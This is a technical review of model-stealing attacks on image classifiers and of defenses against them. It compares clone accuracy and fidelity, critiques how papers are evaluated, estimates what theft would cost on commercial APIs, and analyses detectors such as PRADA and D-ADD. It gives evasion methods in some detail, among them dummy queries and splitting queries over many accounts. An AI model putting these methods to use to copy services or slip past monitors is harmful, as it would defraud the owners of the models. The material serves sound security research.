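The clone trained on CINIC-10 photographs was less accurate and had lower overall fidelity, but it reproduced more of the victim's errors. Some of those matches must be coincidence, because certain images are hard for any network, and different networks tend to give the same wrong answer for them.

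### Skill that didn't come from the victim

The ResNet-34 clone was 96.67% accurate, 3 percentage points more than the victim it copied, but some of that accuracy came from ImageNet pretraining. The pretrained victim, which has the same architecture and also started from ImageNet weights, learned CIFAR-10 from the true labels and reached 97.14%. The stolen labels were thus about as good for training as the data set's own. They would save a thief the cost of labeling 45,000 images.

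Pretraining seems to matter most when queries are few. With 1,000 of the victim's own images, the SimpleNet clone, trained from random weights, reached 51.01% fidelity, while the pretrained ResNet-18 clone reached 82.50%. After 45,000 queries, the gap had shrunk to 2 points. SimpleNet is also a smaller network, so pretraining may not explain all of the early gap.

By the same calculation as before, the SimpleNet clone matched 48% of the mistakes made by the ResNet-34 trained from scratch, more than twice the share that the pretrained ResNet-34 clone matched. A clone that starts with less information about photographs depends more on the victim's answers, including the wrong ones. It also makes more mistakes of its own, some of which will match the victim's by chance.

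The size of the pretrained clone made less difference. ResNet-18 scored almost 4 points higher than ResNet-34 with 1,000 of the victim's own images, and the two scored almost the same with 45,000. Oliynyk and colleagues conclude that an attacker should choose a network to suit the amount and difficulty of the data, rather than to match the victim's size.

How the owner trained the victim can also matter more than the victim's accuracy. The SimpleNet clone trained on 45,000 generated images had a fidelity of 68.34% to the ResNet-34 trained from scratch but only 51.01% to the more accurate pretrained one. The pretrained victim may rely on visual features that a network starting from random weights can't easily learn from those images. So the rule that accurate victims are easier to copy holds best when the attacker has good images and a pretrained clone.

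The results with generated images don't include the clone's accuracy before its first query, which is needed to judge how much the victim's labels helped. The best ResNet-18 clone in the table of active-learning gains was 78.91% accurate, while Shi and colleagues' clone, pretrained on Stable Diffusion images, was 80.6% accurate with no queries. The victims and training methods differ, but the victim's labels may have contributed much less to these scores than readers would expect from the query counts.

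### Scores the attacker can't see

Oliynyk and colleagues also measured what an attacker without the CIFAR-10 test set would see, by testing each clone on 5,000 held-out images of the kind used for its queries. These are the fidelities of the ResNet-18 clones to the ResNet-34 trained from scratch:

| Images sent | Queries | On held-out images of the same kind | On the CIFAR-10 test set |
|---|---|---|---|
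| Generated | 1,000 | 91.22% | 66.32% |
| Generated | 45,000 | 92.94% | 77.28% |
| CINIC-10 | 1,000 | 67.70% | 71.49% |
| CINIC-10 | 45,000 | 77.88% | 89.64% |

An attacker who tested the clone on generated images would think it was nearly finished after 1,000 queries and would hardly notice the 11-point improvement that followed. Testing on CINIC-10 photographs would lead the attacker to underestimate the clone, because they are harder to classify than those in CIFAR-10.

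Measuring fidelity on held-out images requires querying the victim for their labels. The study's budgets seem to exclude these queries, so an attacker who used this check with a budget of 1,000 would send 6,000 queries in total.

### Few papers test the same attack

Oliynyk and colleagues wrote their August 2025 review of 47 papers partly to find out how many of the results were comparable. The papers' setups overlap, with 38 attacking CIFAR-10 classifiers. ResNet-34 is the most common victim and ResNet-18 the most common clone.

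The attackers, however, start with very different knowledge. The review sorts them into 24 combinations, based on four kinds of data, three kinds of answers (labels, probabilities, or explanations and gradients), and whether the clone shares the victim's architecture. The largest group contains at most 11 papers, in which the attacker sends unrelated photographs, receives only labels, and uses a different architecture. A quarter of the combinations have no papers, and more than half have three or fewer.

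Even papers in the same group may not be comparable, because they may differ in pretraining. The reviewers couldn't group papers by pretraining because so few report it. Only 7 of the 47 state whether the victim started from pretrained weights, and only 18 state this for the clone. Of those 18, nine trained the clone from scratch, seven used pretrained weights and two tried both. For the other 29, readers can't tell whether a good score came from the attack or from the clone's starting weights.

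The definition of the attacker's data can hide a similar advantage. Some researchers call data "original" only if the victim trained on those exact images, while others include unseen images from the same collection. The review puts both in the same category, although the choice affects how many of the victim's answers are wrong.

Transferability is even harder to compare. The review lists 12 papers that report it, and their limits on how much each pixel can change vary from 1% to 90% of the full range. The reviewers conclude that these scores can't be used to rank attacks.

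The review divides each query count by the number of images in the victim's training set. For CIFAR-10, 45,000 queries come to 0.9 per training image, and 8 million come to 160. This ratio makes query counts easier to compare across data sets of different sizes, but it doesn't adjust for how hard the task is. Only 8 of the papers attack CIFAR-100 classifiers, so most published scores come from tasks with about ten classes.

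### One attack with two very different scores

The attack DFHL-RS shows how far apart two published scores can be. Yuan and colleagues' CIFAR-10 clone was 77.86% accurate. In *Exploring Query Efficient Data Generation towards Data-free Model Stealing*, the QEDG paper, the same method appears under the name HEE with an accuracy of 34.82%. Both clones were ResNet-18 networks trained on labels alone, but much else differed:

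| | Yuan and colleagues | QEDG paper |
|---|---|---|
| Victim | ResNet-18 with adversarial training | ResNet-34 |
| Victim's accuracy | 82.57% | Not stated |
| Queries | 38.4 million | 1 million |
| Clone's accuracy | 77.86% | 34.82% |

The smaller query budget probably explains a large part of the gap. When Yuan and colleagues halved their budget, accuracy fell by 2 to 4 points. Going from 38.4 million queries to 1 million takes a little over five halvings. Even if each halving lowered accuracy by 4 points, the clone would still be about 57% accurate, which leaves 22 points of the gap unexplained.

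The loss could grow faster than that, because each round of DFHL-RS uses 128,000 queries but adds only 256 new images. A million queries would cover fewer than eight rounds, so the attack would have only about 2,000 generated images. A fair test at this budget would need different settings, such as fewer queries per round.

The victims may account for some of the rest. Yuan and colleagues tried two victim architectures and three kinds of adversarial training, and the clone's accuracy stayed between 71% and 78%. But they used adversarial training on every victim, so the results don't show how DFHL-RS performs against an ordinary classifier. The training settings also differ. Yuan and colleagues started with a learning rate of 0.1, which sets the size of each training step, and gradually reduced it, while the QEDG researchers give a starting rate of 0.01 for their clones.

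Both scores could be correct. The lower one shows that DFHL-RS did badly in someone else's setup with a fortieth of its usual query budget, which is relevant to an attacker who can make few queries. It isn't evidence that the attack fails when run as its designers intended.

Query budget explains less of the gap between DFTA's published scores. Its designers reported 61.9% accuracy with 60,000 queries, while the QEDG paper reports 39.45% with 50,000. Using a sixth fewer queries is unlikely to lower accuracy by 22 points, so most of the gap probably comes from differences in the victim or the training settings. Researchers also have more reason to tune their own attack than a competitor's.

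### A "consistency" score that isn't fidelity

The QEDG researchers also report a percentage they call consistency, which looks like fidelity but appears to be Cohen's kappa. Kappa measures how far two sets of labels agree beyond what chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, which is the fidelity, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if the two models' labels were unrelated. The QEDG paper gives the standard formula but swaps the definitions of the two symbols. $p_e$ is calculated by multiplying the shares of inputs that the two models put in each class, then adding up the products for all classes. If the victim's answers are spread evenly over ten classes, $p_e$ is 10%. A clone that answers "cat" every time then has a fidelity of 10% and a kappa of zero.

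The consistency figures can't be fidelity, as one of the MNIST results shows. DaST's clone had an accuracy of 11.62% and a consistency of 1.14%. Fidelity can't be lower than the sum of the two models' accuracies minus 100%, so a fidelity of 1.14% would require a victim with an accuracy below 90%, but a ResNet-34 normally gets about 99% of these digits right. If the consistency figure is kappa, it implies a fidelity of 11.0%, which is possible with a victim that accurate.

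For ten evenly spread classes, fidelity is 10% plus nine-tenths of kappa. Converting the CIFAR-10 figures gives:

| Attack | Clone's accuracy | Reported "consistency" | Implied fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DaST | 11.92% | 2.18% | 12.0% |
| DFHL-RS | 34.82% | 28.69% | 35.8% |
| DFTA | 39.45% | 34.03% | 40.6% |
| QEDG | 43.86% | 39.45% | 45.5% |

The implied fidelities are close to the accuracies, as they should be when the victim is right most of the time. The same holds for the paper's MNIST and Fashion-MNIST results, except for DFTA on MNIST. Its consistency implies a fidelity of 69.0%, which is too high for a clone with 64.42% accuracy and a victim that is almost always right, so that entry may be an error.

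Anyone who mistook QEDG's kappa of 39.45% for fidelity would wrongly rank it below an attack with a fidelity of 42%. Kappa is still worth reporting, especially for victims with few classes, where fidelity can look high. With two equally common classes, a fidelity of 75% gives a kappa of only 0.5. Neither formula uses the true classes, but both scores tend to rise with the victim's accuracy because clones copy right answers more easily than mistakes. This contradicts the QEDG researchers' claim that kappa isn't affected by the victim's accuracy.

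### What an evaluation should report

Oliynyk and colleagues recommend that researchers describe the attacker's knowledge in full, report both accuracy and fidelity, and test each part of a new attack separately. Combined with the problems above, their advice suggests this minimum:

- The architecture of the victim and the clone, and whether each one, or any generator, started from pretrained weights. If so, the report should name the data used for pretraining.
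- The source of the attacker's images, any overlap with the victim's training or test data, and the exact form of the victim's answers.
- The victim's accuracy alongside the clone's accuracy and fidelity, all on the same unmodified test set. Fidelity should also appear separately for the victim's right answers and its mistakes.
- The clone's scores before the first query. If the attacker's images come with true labels, a clone trained on those labels is a useful second comparison.
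- Scores at several query counts, with every query included, even those used to choose settings or check progress.
- The spread of results over repeated runs, since single runs can differ by several points.
- For transferability, the method used to make the adversarial examples and the largest change allowed.
- For every rival attack, the settings used, the score its designers published, and an explanation of any large difference.

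## Do the attacks work on commercial services, and do they pay?

Most experiments on model stealing target a model that the researchers trained and ran themselves. A few target commercial services, which are of two kinds. Some train a classifier on images that the customer uploads, while others sell answers from a classifier that the company trained. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) describes one of each from Google. Customers used the Prediction API to train models on their own data, whereas Google trained Cloud Vision on large amounts of its own data. An attack on the first kind copies the researchers' own model, even though it runs on a company's computers.

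### Victims that the researchers trained

For the MetaMind test, Papernot and colleagues uploaded 50,000 handwritten digits from MNIST. The service trained a network for 36 hours, kept its design hidden, and returned only labels when queried. Training the clone took about 6,400 queries. The researchers also trained victim models on MNIST at Amazon and Google, each about 92% accurate. Amazon returned probabilities, which the researchers discarded. After 800 queries, adversarial examples made with a simple clone fooled the Amazon model 96.19% of the time and the Google model 88.94% of the time.

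Papernot and colleagues don't report the accuracy or fidelity of the Amazon and Google clones, so those tests are evidence about evasion rather than copying. Amazon's documentation also showed that its model was a logistic regression, a linear classifier that in theory can be copied with few queries, so we can infer little about deep networks from its weakness.

*Exploring Query Efficient Data Generation towards Data-free Model Stealing* describes a newer test on Microsoft's Custom Vision service, again with a victim that the researchers had trained on MNIST. QEDG's clone was about as accurate with 20,000 queries as DFTA's was with 100,000. But MNIST is a very easy task, and QEDG did much worse on color photographs.

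These tests show that the attacks work through a real interface, against a network whose design the attacker doesn't know. They are weak evidence about a company's product, because the researchers knew exactly what data the victim was trained on, and most of Papernot and colleagues' clones started from digits in the same collection. A company's classifier may have hundreds of classes and be trained on images that no outsider has seen.

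### Victims that the companies trained

In *CloudLeak*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2020) attacked both kinds of service using images altered to lie near the decision boundary. They themselves trained four of the victim models below. The other two were Face++'s emotion classifier and Clarifai's filter for images unsuitable for work.

| Victim | Trained by | Queries | Victim's accuracy | Clone's accuracy | Fees |
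|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, traffic signs | Researchers | 2,150 | 77.93% | 76.05% | $2.15 |
| Microsoft, flowers | Researchers | 2,550 | 90.69% | 88.14% | $7.65 |
| Google, flowers | Researchers | 2,550 | 89.22% | 88.14% | Not stated |
| IBM, faces | Researchers | 3,320 | 84.94% | 83.73% | Not stated |
| Face++, emotions | Company | 2,000 | 72.10% | 70.76% | $1.00 |
| Clarifai, unsuitable images | Company | 1,500 | 92.10% | 91.60% | $1.80 |

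The last two rows are the best evidence here that someone can copy a company's own classifier cheaply. The clones came within 2 percentage points of the originals for less than $2 each. But the attackers had a lot of help. For Face++, the queries came from 4,900 photographs of 70 people posing seven emotions, and the clone started from a network that already recognized faces. For Clarifai, the researchers gathered 1,500 images, half of them unsuitable, and also took their test images from GitHub.

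The attacker therefore had the correct labels for the original photographs before querying the victim. Yu and colleagues don't report results for a clone trained on those labels, which would have shown how much the victim contributed. The victim's answers to the altered images do seem to have helped, because with the same number of unaltered images the Clarifai clone reached only 76.10% and the Face++ clone only 58.10%.

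These tests also provide little evidence about label-only services, because Yu and colleagues list all five providers as returning confidence scores. Raj and colleagues state that many real services return only the top label, but MetaMind was the only service in these experiments that clearly did.

The 2018 attack by Correia-Silva and colleagues on Microsoft's emotion service is the closest thing to a label-only theft of a company's product. Their clone achieved at least 97.3% of the service's performance, using many times more queries than CloudLeak. That percentage could be just as high if the service and the clone were both often wrong.

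More recent work on ready-made services has focused on fooling them. Liu and colleagues tested their label-only attack on image-labeling services from Imagga, Google, Tencent and Baidu, but trained no clones. They compared it with only one rival attack because the calls were expensive. Cost may also explain why so few researchers have tried generator attacks on commercial services, since 20 million queries at $1 per 1,000 would cost $20,000.

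### Do thieves use these attacks?

Researchers made all of these copies, and Papernot and colleagues stress that they attacked only models in their own account. The experiments show that theft is possible but don't measure how often it happens. *Beyond Labeling Oracles* cites a 2020 study of industry views in which companies ranked model stealing among the most worrying threats.

Public reports would be a poor guide to how common such thefts are. A thief who sends 2,000 photographs looks like any other paying customer, and Papernot and colleagues point out that several users could split the queries. The copy then runs on the thief's computers, where the original model's owner can't see it.

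Recent security research is also turning to language models. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *From Models to Services*, reviewed 120 studies of attacks and defenses, all for services that run language models. They found that researchers test defenses on production services less than half as often as they test attacks.

### Whose data does the work?

In *Beyond Labeling Oracles*, Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues argue that the threat is often exaggerated because successful attackers already have much of what they are supposed to steal. If an attacker has images like the victim's training data, the victim supplies only labels, which the attacker could buy elsewhere. Without such images, the attacker needs an enormous number of queries.

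Their experiments give the attacker a random share of the victim's own training images. Against a CIFAR-10 victim that had 95.54% accuracy and returned probabilities, a tenth of the images produced a clone with 79.21% accuracy, and half produced one with 92.09%. The researchers then added other images until the number of queries equaled the size of the training set. This raised the clone's accuracy by up to 50% for an attacker with 1% of the training images, but by at most 1.4% for an attacker with half of them.

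Some of these tests also covered victims that returned only labels:

| Share of training images | Other queries | Clone's accuracy, labels only | Clone's accuracy, probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Random noise | 26.43% | 47.24% |
| 1% | House numbers | 68.14% | 75.33% |
| 10% | Random noise | 81.31% | 82.56% |

When the other images were noise, raising the share of real training images from 1% to 10% added 55 points to the label-only clone's score, which supports the argument. But replacing the noise with pictures of house numbers, which are unrelated to CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles, added 42 points without any more training images. The attacker's own data matters most once there is a fair amount of it, though with less of it the choice of other images also matters a great deal.

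Shafran and colleagues also changed the victim so that it gave plausible but false answers whenever its confidence was low, as it often is on unfamiliar images. The extra queries then helped much less, and some clones did worse than if the attacker had sent only the real training images. This confirms that attackers without the right data depend on informative answers to unfamiliar images. Ordinary services do give such answers, so the change is a protection that an owner could add rather than a limit on current attacks.

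One of their supporting figures is much weaker. They estimate that a random input has a 0.00001% chance of resembling the CIFAR-10 victim's data. They count an input as similar if the victim's confidence is above 90% after they soften its probabilities with a temperature of 2. Without the softening, the same test counts 59% of random inputs as similar, so the estimate mostly reflects the choice of temperature.

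### What if a public generator supplies the images?

Shafran and colleagues used synthetic images from DFME. Attackers can now get much more realistic ones from Stable Diffusion, which weakens the claim that they need data like the victim's. Shi and colleagues' clone was 80.6% accurate before its first query. Shafran and colleagues' attacker reached about the same accuracy with a tenth of the victim's training images, although the two teams trained their clones differently.

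Public image encoders, which are networks that turn images into lists of numbers, also help attackers. *Pre-trained Encoder Inference* (2024) describes a way to find out which public encoder a service is built on. Clones that started from the same encoder did 2 to 20 times better than clones trained from scratch. An attacker with the right encoder can therefore manage with fewer suitable images.

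But the reply does not refute the other half of the argument, because the prompt that generates each picture also supplies its label. The attacker therefore has even less need to pay the victim for labels, except where prompts are unreliable, as with satellite images.

### What do the labels cost?

Shafran and colleagues propose a simple test of whether stealing pays. Suppose the owner labels n images at a price of p each and spends c to collect each one, while the attacker sends $n_a$ queries at a price of $p_a$ and spends $c_a$ to obtain each input. If the clone is as good as the victim, the theft pays when

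$$n_a\,(p_a + c_a) < n\,(p + c)$$

At 2024 prices, having people label all 60,000 CIFAR-10 images would cost $2,000 through Google or $2,400 through Amazon. The images are practically free, since anyone can collect such photographs from the web. DFME uses 20 million queries, so it costs less than Amazon's labeling only if each query costs less than $0.00012. An attacker who sends 3,000 real images could pay up to 80 cents per query without spending more than $2,400 on queries.

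The second comparison makes the attack look better than it is, because a clone trained on 3,000 images would be much less accurate than the victim. It also leaves out the obvious alternative of having people label the same 3,000 images, which would cost $120 at Amazon's price of 4 cents each.

The fees in CloudLeak ranged from $0.50 to $3 per 1,000 queries in 2020. The next table uses Microsoft's price for the traffic-sign model, $1 per 1,000, and shows the full range beside it:

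| Queries | At $1 per 1,000 | At $0.50 to $3 per 1,000 | People labeling the same images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $10 | $5 to $30 | $400 |
| 45,000 | $45 | $22.50 to $135 | $1,800 |
| 8 million | $8,000 | $4,000 to $24,000 | $320,000 |

At the middle price, the victim labels an image about 40 times more cheaply than people do, and at the highest price 13 times more cheaply. These prices are several years old, but even a large change would be unlikely to make people the cheaper source. Shafran and colleagues' statement that the victim isn't necessarily the cheapest source of labels is therefore hard to defend for an attacker who already has good photographs. Such an attacker can get 45,000 labels for $45. With that many labelled photographs of the same ten kinds of object as CIFAR-10, Oliynyk and colleagues' label-only clone reached almost 90% accuracy.

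The attack in the last row is best compared with paying people to label the 60,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, which would cost $2,400. No one would pay people to label 8 million generated patterns, most of which show nothing recognizable. Even at $0.50 per 1,000 labels, the attack costs $4,000, and it gives a worse result. Sanyal and colleagues' clone, made from drawn shapes and 8 million labels, was 84.51% accurate, while a network trained on the labeled photographs can exceed 95%.

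At $1 per 1,000 queries, $2,400 buys 2.4 million. Some generator attacks use far fewer, but their CIFAR-10 clones are poor. IDEAL's clone reached 68.82% accuracy with 250,000 queries, which would cost $250, and QEDG's reached 43.86% with 30,000, which would cost $30. For everyday objects, stealing without any real images seems to be poor value whether the attacker makes few queries or many. An owner could make it even poorer value by charging heavy users more, or by making clients do some computation for each answer.

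The comparison changes when labels require an expert. A specialist's reading of an ultrasound image costs far more than 4 cents, and Shafran and colleagues accept that medical data may be an exception. The comparison also changes when the attacker wants to copy the victim's mistakes, which human labelers can't supply.

An attacker who only wants a working classifier of common objects may save too little for the attack to be worthwhile. Buying 45,000 labels from the victim instead of from people saves about $1,750, before subtracting the costs of computing and the attacker's time. A few days of an engineer's pay could easily exceed that.

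## Can a service that returns only labels still resist copying?

Many defenses against model stealing change the victim's probabilities but leave the top class alone. Such a service might return 52% husky, 47% truck and 1% wolf for the husky photograph, which would not affect a customer who only wants the top class. But an attacker can also discard the probabilities and train on the top class alone. *Isolation and Induction* (2023) raises this objection against one such defense, and *D-ADD* extends it to the whole group. A service that returns only labels has no probabilities to distort, so it would have to change the labels themselves, and the wrong answers may go to paying customers.

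The owner can still watch for suspicious queries, selectively return wrong labels, train the classifier so that its labels are less useful for copying, or make queries more expensive.

### Watching each client's queries

PRADA, the detector that Juuti and colleagues proposed, compares each new image a client sends with the stored images from that client. It measures the distance to the nearest one that the victim put in the same class. For ordinary customers, these distances roughly follow a normal distribution. In a Jacobian-based attack they don't, because the attacker makes each new image by moving every pixel of an earlier one by the same step λ. If no pixel reaches its limit, the two images are exactly $\lambda\sqrt{d}$ apart, where $d$ is the number of pixels, so the distances cluster at that value. For a 28 × 28 digit and a step of 0.1, that distance is 2.8.

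After about 100 queries, PRADA discards distances more than three standard deviations from the mean and computes the Shapiro-Wilk statistic for the rest:

$$W = \frac{\left(\sum_i a_i\, x_{(i)}\right)^2}{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2}$$

Here $x_{(i)}$ is the i-th smallest distance, $\bar{x}$ is the mean, and the constants $a_i$ come from the values expected from a normal distribution. W is close to 1 when the distances are normally distributed, and PRADA raises an alarm when W falls below a threshold δ.

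On handwritten digits, with δ at 0.96, PRADA caught Papernot and colleagues' attack after 120 queries, the first 100 of which were real digits. None of the simulated honest clients set off an alarm. On traffic signs, with δ at 0.87, PRADA missed an attack designed by Juuti and colleagues, which takes larger steps. Raising δ to 0.94 let PRADA catch it after 440 queries, but also caused many false alarms for a simulated self-driving car. The car sends 30 pictures of the same sign as it approaches, and these are also unusually close together.

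An attacker who knows about PRADA can add dummy queries so that the distances between queries fit a bell curve. Juuti and colleagues estimate this takes 3 to 10 extra queries for every useful one. Hiding a 1,600-query attack on the digit classifier would take 14,274 dummies, which at $1 per 1,000 queries raises the bill from $1.60 to about $16. The true cost may be higher, because the researchers only simulated the distances. When they tried to make real images with the right distances, for instance by adding random noise, PRADA still detected the attack or the search took too long.

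Attackers can evade PRADA more easily by using several accounts. PRADA tests each client separately, and only after 100 queries, so 65 accounts could send the 6,400 queries of the MetaMind attack without being tested. The owner could pool the queries of all clients, but in *BDPL*, Zheng, Ye and colleagues (2019) expect that to cause many false alarms and shut out honest customers.

Generated images can also evade detection when they all come from a single account. *ES Attack* (2020) analyzed 300,000 synthetic images from an attack on a digit classifier, and PRADA flagged none of them.

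Natural photographs are also a problem, because the distances between them look normal whether or not the sender is honest. *D-ADD* compares PRADA with two detectors that judge each query by how hard it is for the victim to classify, one using the victim's confidence and the other a related score called energy. The table shows the share of attack queries that each detector missed when its threshold let 95% of honest queries through. STL-10 is another collection of photographs, and nine of its ten classes also appear in CIFAR-10.

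| Victim's data | Honest queries | Attack queries | Confidence | Energy | PRADA | D-ADD's detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | 5.3% | 2.2% | 95.6% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 34.5% | 35.5% | 95.5% | 0.03% |
| CIFAR-10 | STL-10, nine classes | CIFAR-100 | 57.8% | 58.1% | 49.2% | 5.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 60.1% | 65.2% | 70.2% | 4.8% |
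| Flowers | Flowers | Indoor scenes | 51.2% | 63.5% | 17.7% | 0.0% |

PRADA did no better than chance in the first two tests. Confidence and energy worked well on digits, but on photographs they let through a third to two-thirds of the attack queries while refusing one in twenty legitimate queries.

Later detectors such as *FDINet* (2023) use features (the numbers a network's hidden layers compute) instead of pixels. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* still includes PRADA among three query detectors for language models.

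### Random answers near the boundary

Instead of looking for attackers, Zheng and colleagues' defense, BDPL, gives every client unreliable answers close to the decision boundary. It borrows from differential privacy, a way of adding noise so that answers reveal little about a secret. The 2019 version handles classifiers with two classes:

1. Shift the client's input by a distance Δ up and down along each feature, and check whether the victim's label changes for any of these shifted copies.
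2. If no label changes, return the true label.
3. If one does, the input is near the boundary. Return the true label with probability $p$ and the opposite label otherwise, where

$$p = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\sqrt{e^{2\epsilon}-1}}{2+2e^{\epsilon}}$$

4. Store the answer, and return the same one if anybody sends that input again.

A smaller ε means more noise. At ε = 0.01, the setting in the main tests, the service returns a label other than the one its classifier chose for 46.5% of queries near the boundary. The check in step 1 needs two extra classifications per feature, which is 226 for a record with 113 features and would be 6,144 for a CIFAR-10 photograph.

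The researchers protected small classifiers of mushrooms and census records from an attacker who searches for the boundary. On inputs near the boundary, the defense lowered the clone's fidelity by up to 12 percentage points. It lowered fidelity there by 5 to 7 points more than flipping labels uniformly at random did, when both methods left the clone with the same overall fidelity. In three of the four main tests, more than 80% of the answers were still true after 20,000 queries. Honest customers would probably get a smaller share of wrong answers than the attacker, since most of their inputs lie farther from the boundary.

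Zheng and colleagues argue that the attacker can't learn the boundary within this zone however many queries they send. That seems too strong. Their guarantee covers what an attacker can infer from a pair of answers, but an attacker can get around stored noise by taking a majority vote over neighboring inputs. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 1,850 neighbors are enough to find the true label with 99% confidence, provided they all lie on the same side of the boundary. If the classifier is linear, the attacker can more simply find the two edges of the unreliable zone and place the boundary halfway between them, because the zone extends equally far on both sides.

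*A Framework for Understanding Model Extraction Attack and Defense* (Xian, Hong and Ding, 2022) shows that even perfectly random answers make a service less accurate for its customers. Suppose a service replaces its spam filter's labels with random ones for a fifth of all messages. Half of those labels are wrong, so customers get a wrong answer 10% of the time. The attacker's data fit two filters equally well: the real filter, and one that gives the opposite label for every message in that fifth but otherwise agrees with it. An attacker who picks between them at random gets an error of either 0% or 20%, which averages 10%, the same as the customers' error.

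The argument works only if the second filter belongs to the class of models under consideration, and for a linear classifier protected by BDPL it wouldn't. Still, the published results approach such a tie. Xian and colleagues read them as showing about 90% true answers and a clone with 62% fidelity after 1,000 queries, with both numbers nearing 80% by 20,000 queries. *Monitoring-based Differential Privacy Mechanism Against Query-Flooding Parameter Duplication Attack* (2020) notes that fidelity under BDPL could approach 90% when the attacker sends many queries.

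BDPL slows down an attacker who relies on searching for the boundary. It should barely affect an attacker who sends varied photographs, because most of those photographs fall outside the zone.

### Changing one label in a hundred

An owner who can't accept 10% wrong answers might accept 1%. In *Attackers Can Do Better*, Oliynyk and colleagues tested two defenses set to change about 1% of the victim's labels. One slightly alters each input before classifying it. The other, a region-based classifier, returns the most common label in the area around the input. In most cases, the clone's performance fell by no more than 1 percentage point.

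This isn't surprising, because 1% of 45,000 queries is about 450 wrong labels, which should have little effect on a network that also trains on the other 44,550. The noisy-label theorem allows for far more noise. Oliynyk and colleagues conclude that no current preventive defense protects image classifiers from label-only attacks. Their conclusion goes further than their experiment, which didn't include *D-ADD* or any defense that gives wrong labels only to selected users.

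*On Stealing Graph Neural Network Models* (2025) tests attacks on networks that classify items by their links to other items. The victim returned only labels and flipped 10% of them. The paper's attack still outperformed its rivals, but that ranking doesn't show how much fidelity each attack lost to the flipped labels.

### Wrong answers to unfamiliar inputs

An owner gets more protection from each wrong answer by giving wrong answers mainly to attackers. In *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation*, Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019) noticed that the attacks they studied all sent inputs unlike the victim's training data, and that the victim was less confident about them. Their defense treats an input as suspicious if the victim's highest class probability is below a threshold τ. To widen the gap in confidence, they also train the victim to assign equal probability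 to every class on images from an unrelated dataset.

Suspicious inputs get their answers mostly from a second network, the misinformation model $\hat{f}$. For an image x of class y, its training loss is

$$-\log\big(1 - \hat{f}_y(x)\big)$$

The training loss is lowest when the network gives the right class a probability of zero, so the network learns to avoid that class. Its outputs therefore reveal little about what the victim would have predicted.

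Kariyappa and Qureshi report that this lowered the clone's accuracy by up to 40% while lowering accuracy for honest users by less than 0.5%. On a set of flower photographs, the clone reached 14.3% accuracy, compared with 63.6% under an earlier defense that distorts probabilities, with the victim's accuracy similar in both cases. However, the effect on honest users depends on what they send. With τ at 0.7, the owner of the husky would get a wrong answer because the victim's confidence was only 67.5%.

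A related defense, called EDM, trains an ensemble of networks to give dissimilar answers to unfamiliar inputs. Answers that follow no single rule there are hard for a clone to learn. *D-ADD* reports the following accuracies for clones made with Knockoff Nets:

| Victim's data | No defense | Adaptive Misinformation | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.23% | 83.5% | 51.34% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 48.67% | 27.5% | 15.28% |
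| CIFAR-10 | 87.11% | 77.2% | 68.50% |
| CIFAR-100 | 49.31% | 51.0% | 41.16% |
| Flowers | 82.35% | 27.2% | 30.15% |

Both defenses helped a lot on flower images, where the attacker sent pictures of rooms. They helped much less on CIFAR-10, where the attacker sent CIFAR-100 photographs, which look fairly similar to the victim's. Adaptive Misinformation didn't help at all on CIFAR-100.

In all of these tests, the victim returned probabilities. *D-ADD* lists Adaptive Misinformation as unsuitable for hard labels, although a service using it could apparently return only the top class of the misleading answer. The tests did not measure how well the defense would work in that case.

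The larger weakness is the assumption that attackers send unusual inputs. *Defending against Model Extraction for GNNs with Model Reprogramming* (2026) still makes this assumption. *ADS-C* (2026) criticizes detectors for relying on it, but its own defense targets attackers who train on probabilities. Oliynyk and colleagues point out that a monitor shouldn't flag the kind of images the classifier was built for, because honest customers send them too. Their attackers used such images, including some generated by Stable Diffusion.

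### Judging the account as well as the query

The detector in *D-ADD* compares an account's recent queries, as a group, with the victim's training data. It examines them together because a customer may occasionally send a picture of a leopard to a classifier of cats and trucks, but sixteen pictures of leopards and buses in a row are more suspicious.

1. Before opening the service, record the average and the spread (the covariance matrix) of the victim's features for the training images of each class.
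2. For each account, store the features of the last N queries. N is 16 or 32 in the main tests, and the window starts out filled with training images so that new customers aren't flagged.
3. Move each query's features part of the way toward the centers of the classes that the victim thinks likely. This helps honest customers whose photographs differ in background or resolution.
4. Group the stored queries by predicted class and measure how far each group is from the training images of that class.
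5. Average these distances, giving larger groups more weight. If the result is above a threshold, return a random label.

The distance in step 4 is the squared Fréchet distance. If class c has mean $\mu_r$ and covariance $\Sigma_r$ in the training data, and $\mu_a$ and $\Sigma_a$ in the account's queries, it is

$$d_c = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_a \rVert^2 + \mathrm{tr}\Big[\Sigma_r + \Sigma_a - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_a)^{1/2}\Big]$$

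where tr adds up the entries on the diagonal. With a single feature, this is the squared gap between the averages plus the squared gap between the standard deviations. If the training cats have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and an attacker's "cats" have 2 and 1.5, the distance is 4 + 0.25 = 4.25. One leopard among fifteen ordinary cats would barely move either number.

The defense in *D-ADD* reduced the accuracy of clones made by DFMS-HL, an attack that sees only labels, to close to chance. Their accuracy fell from 89.01% to 10.24% on CIFAR-10 and from 68.71% to 2.85% on CIFAR-100. The victim's accuracy dropped by at most 0.37 points. *D-ADD* states in its text that the worst loss is below 0.1%, but its results table shows larger losses. The defense adds less than 5 milliseconds per query.

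These are by far the strongest results for any defense against label-only copying, but they depend on which users are counted as attackers. The researchers measured the victim's accuracy on test images from the same collection as its training images. They used STL-10 photographs only to test the detector. In that test, a threshold that stopped 94% of the attack also flagged 5% of honest queries.

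*D-ADD* treats STL-10 photographs, which mostly show the same kinds of object as CIFAR-10, as legitimate queries. The CINIC-10 photographs that Oliynyk and colleagues used to train an almost 90% accurate clone also show those kinds of object, so a detector that accepts STL-10 will probably accept much of CINIC-10.

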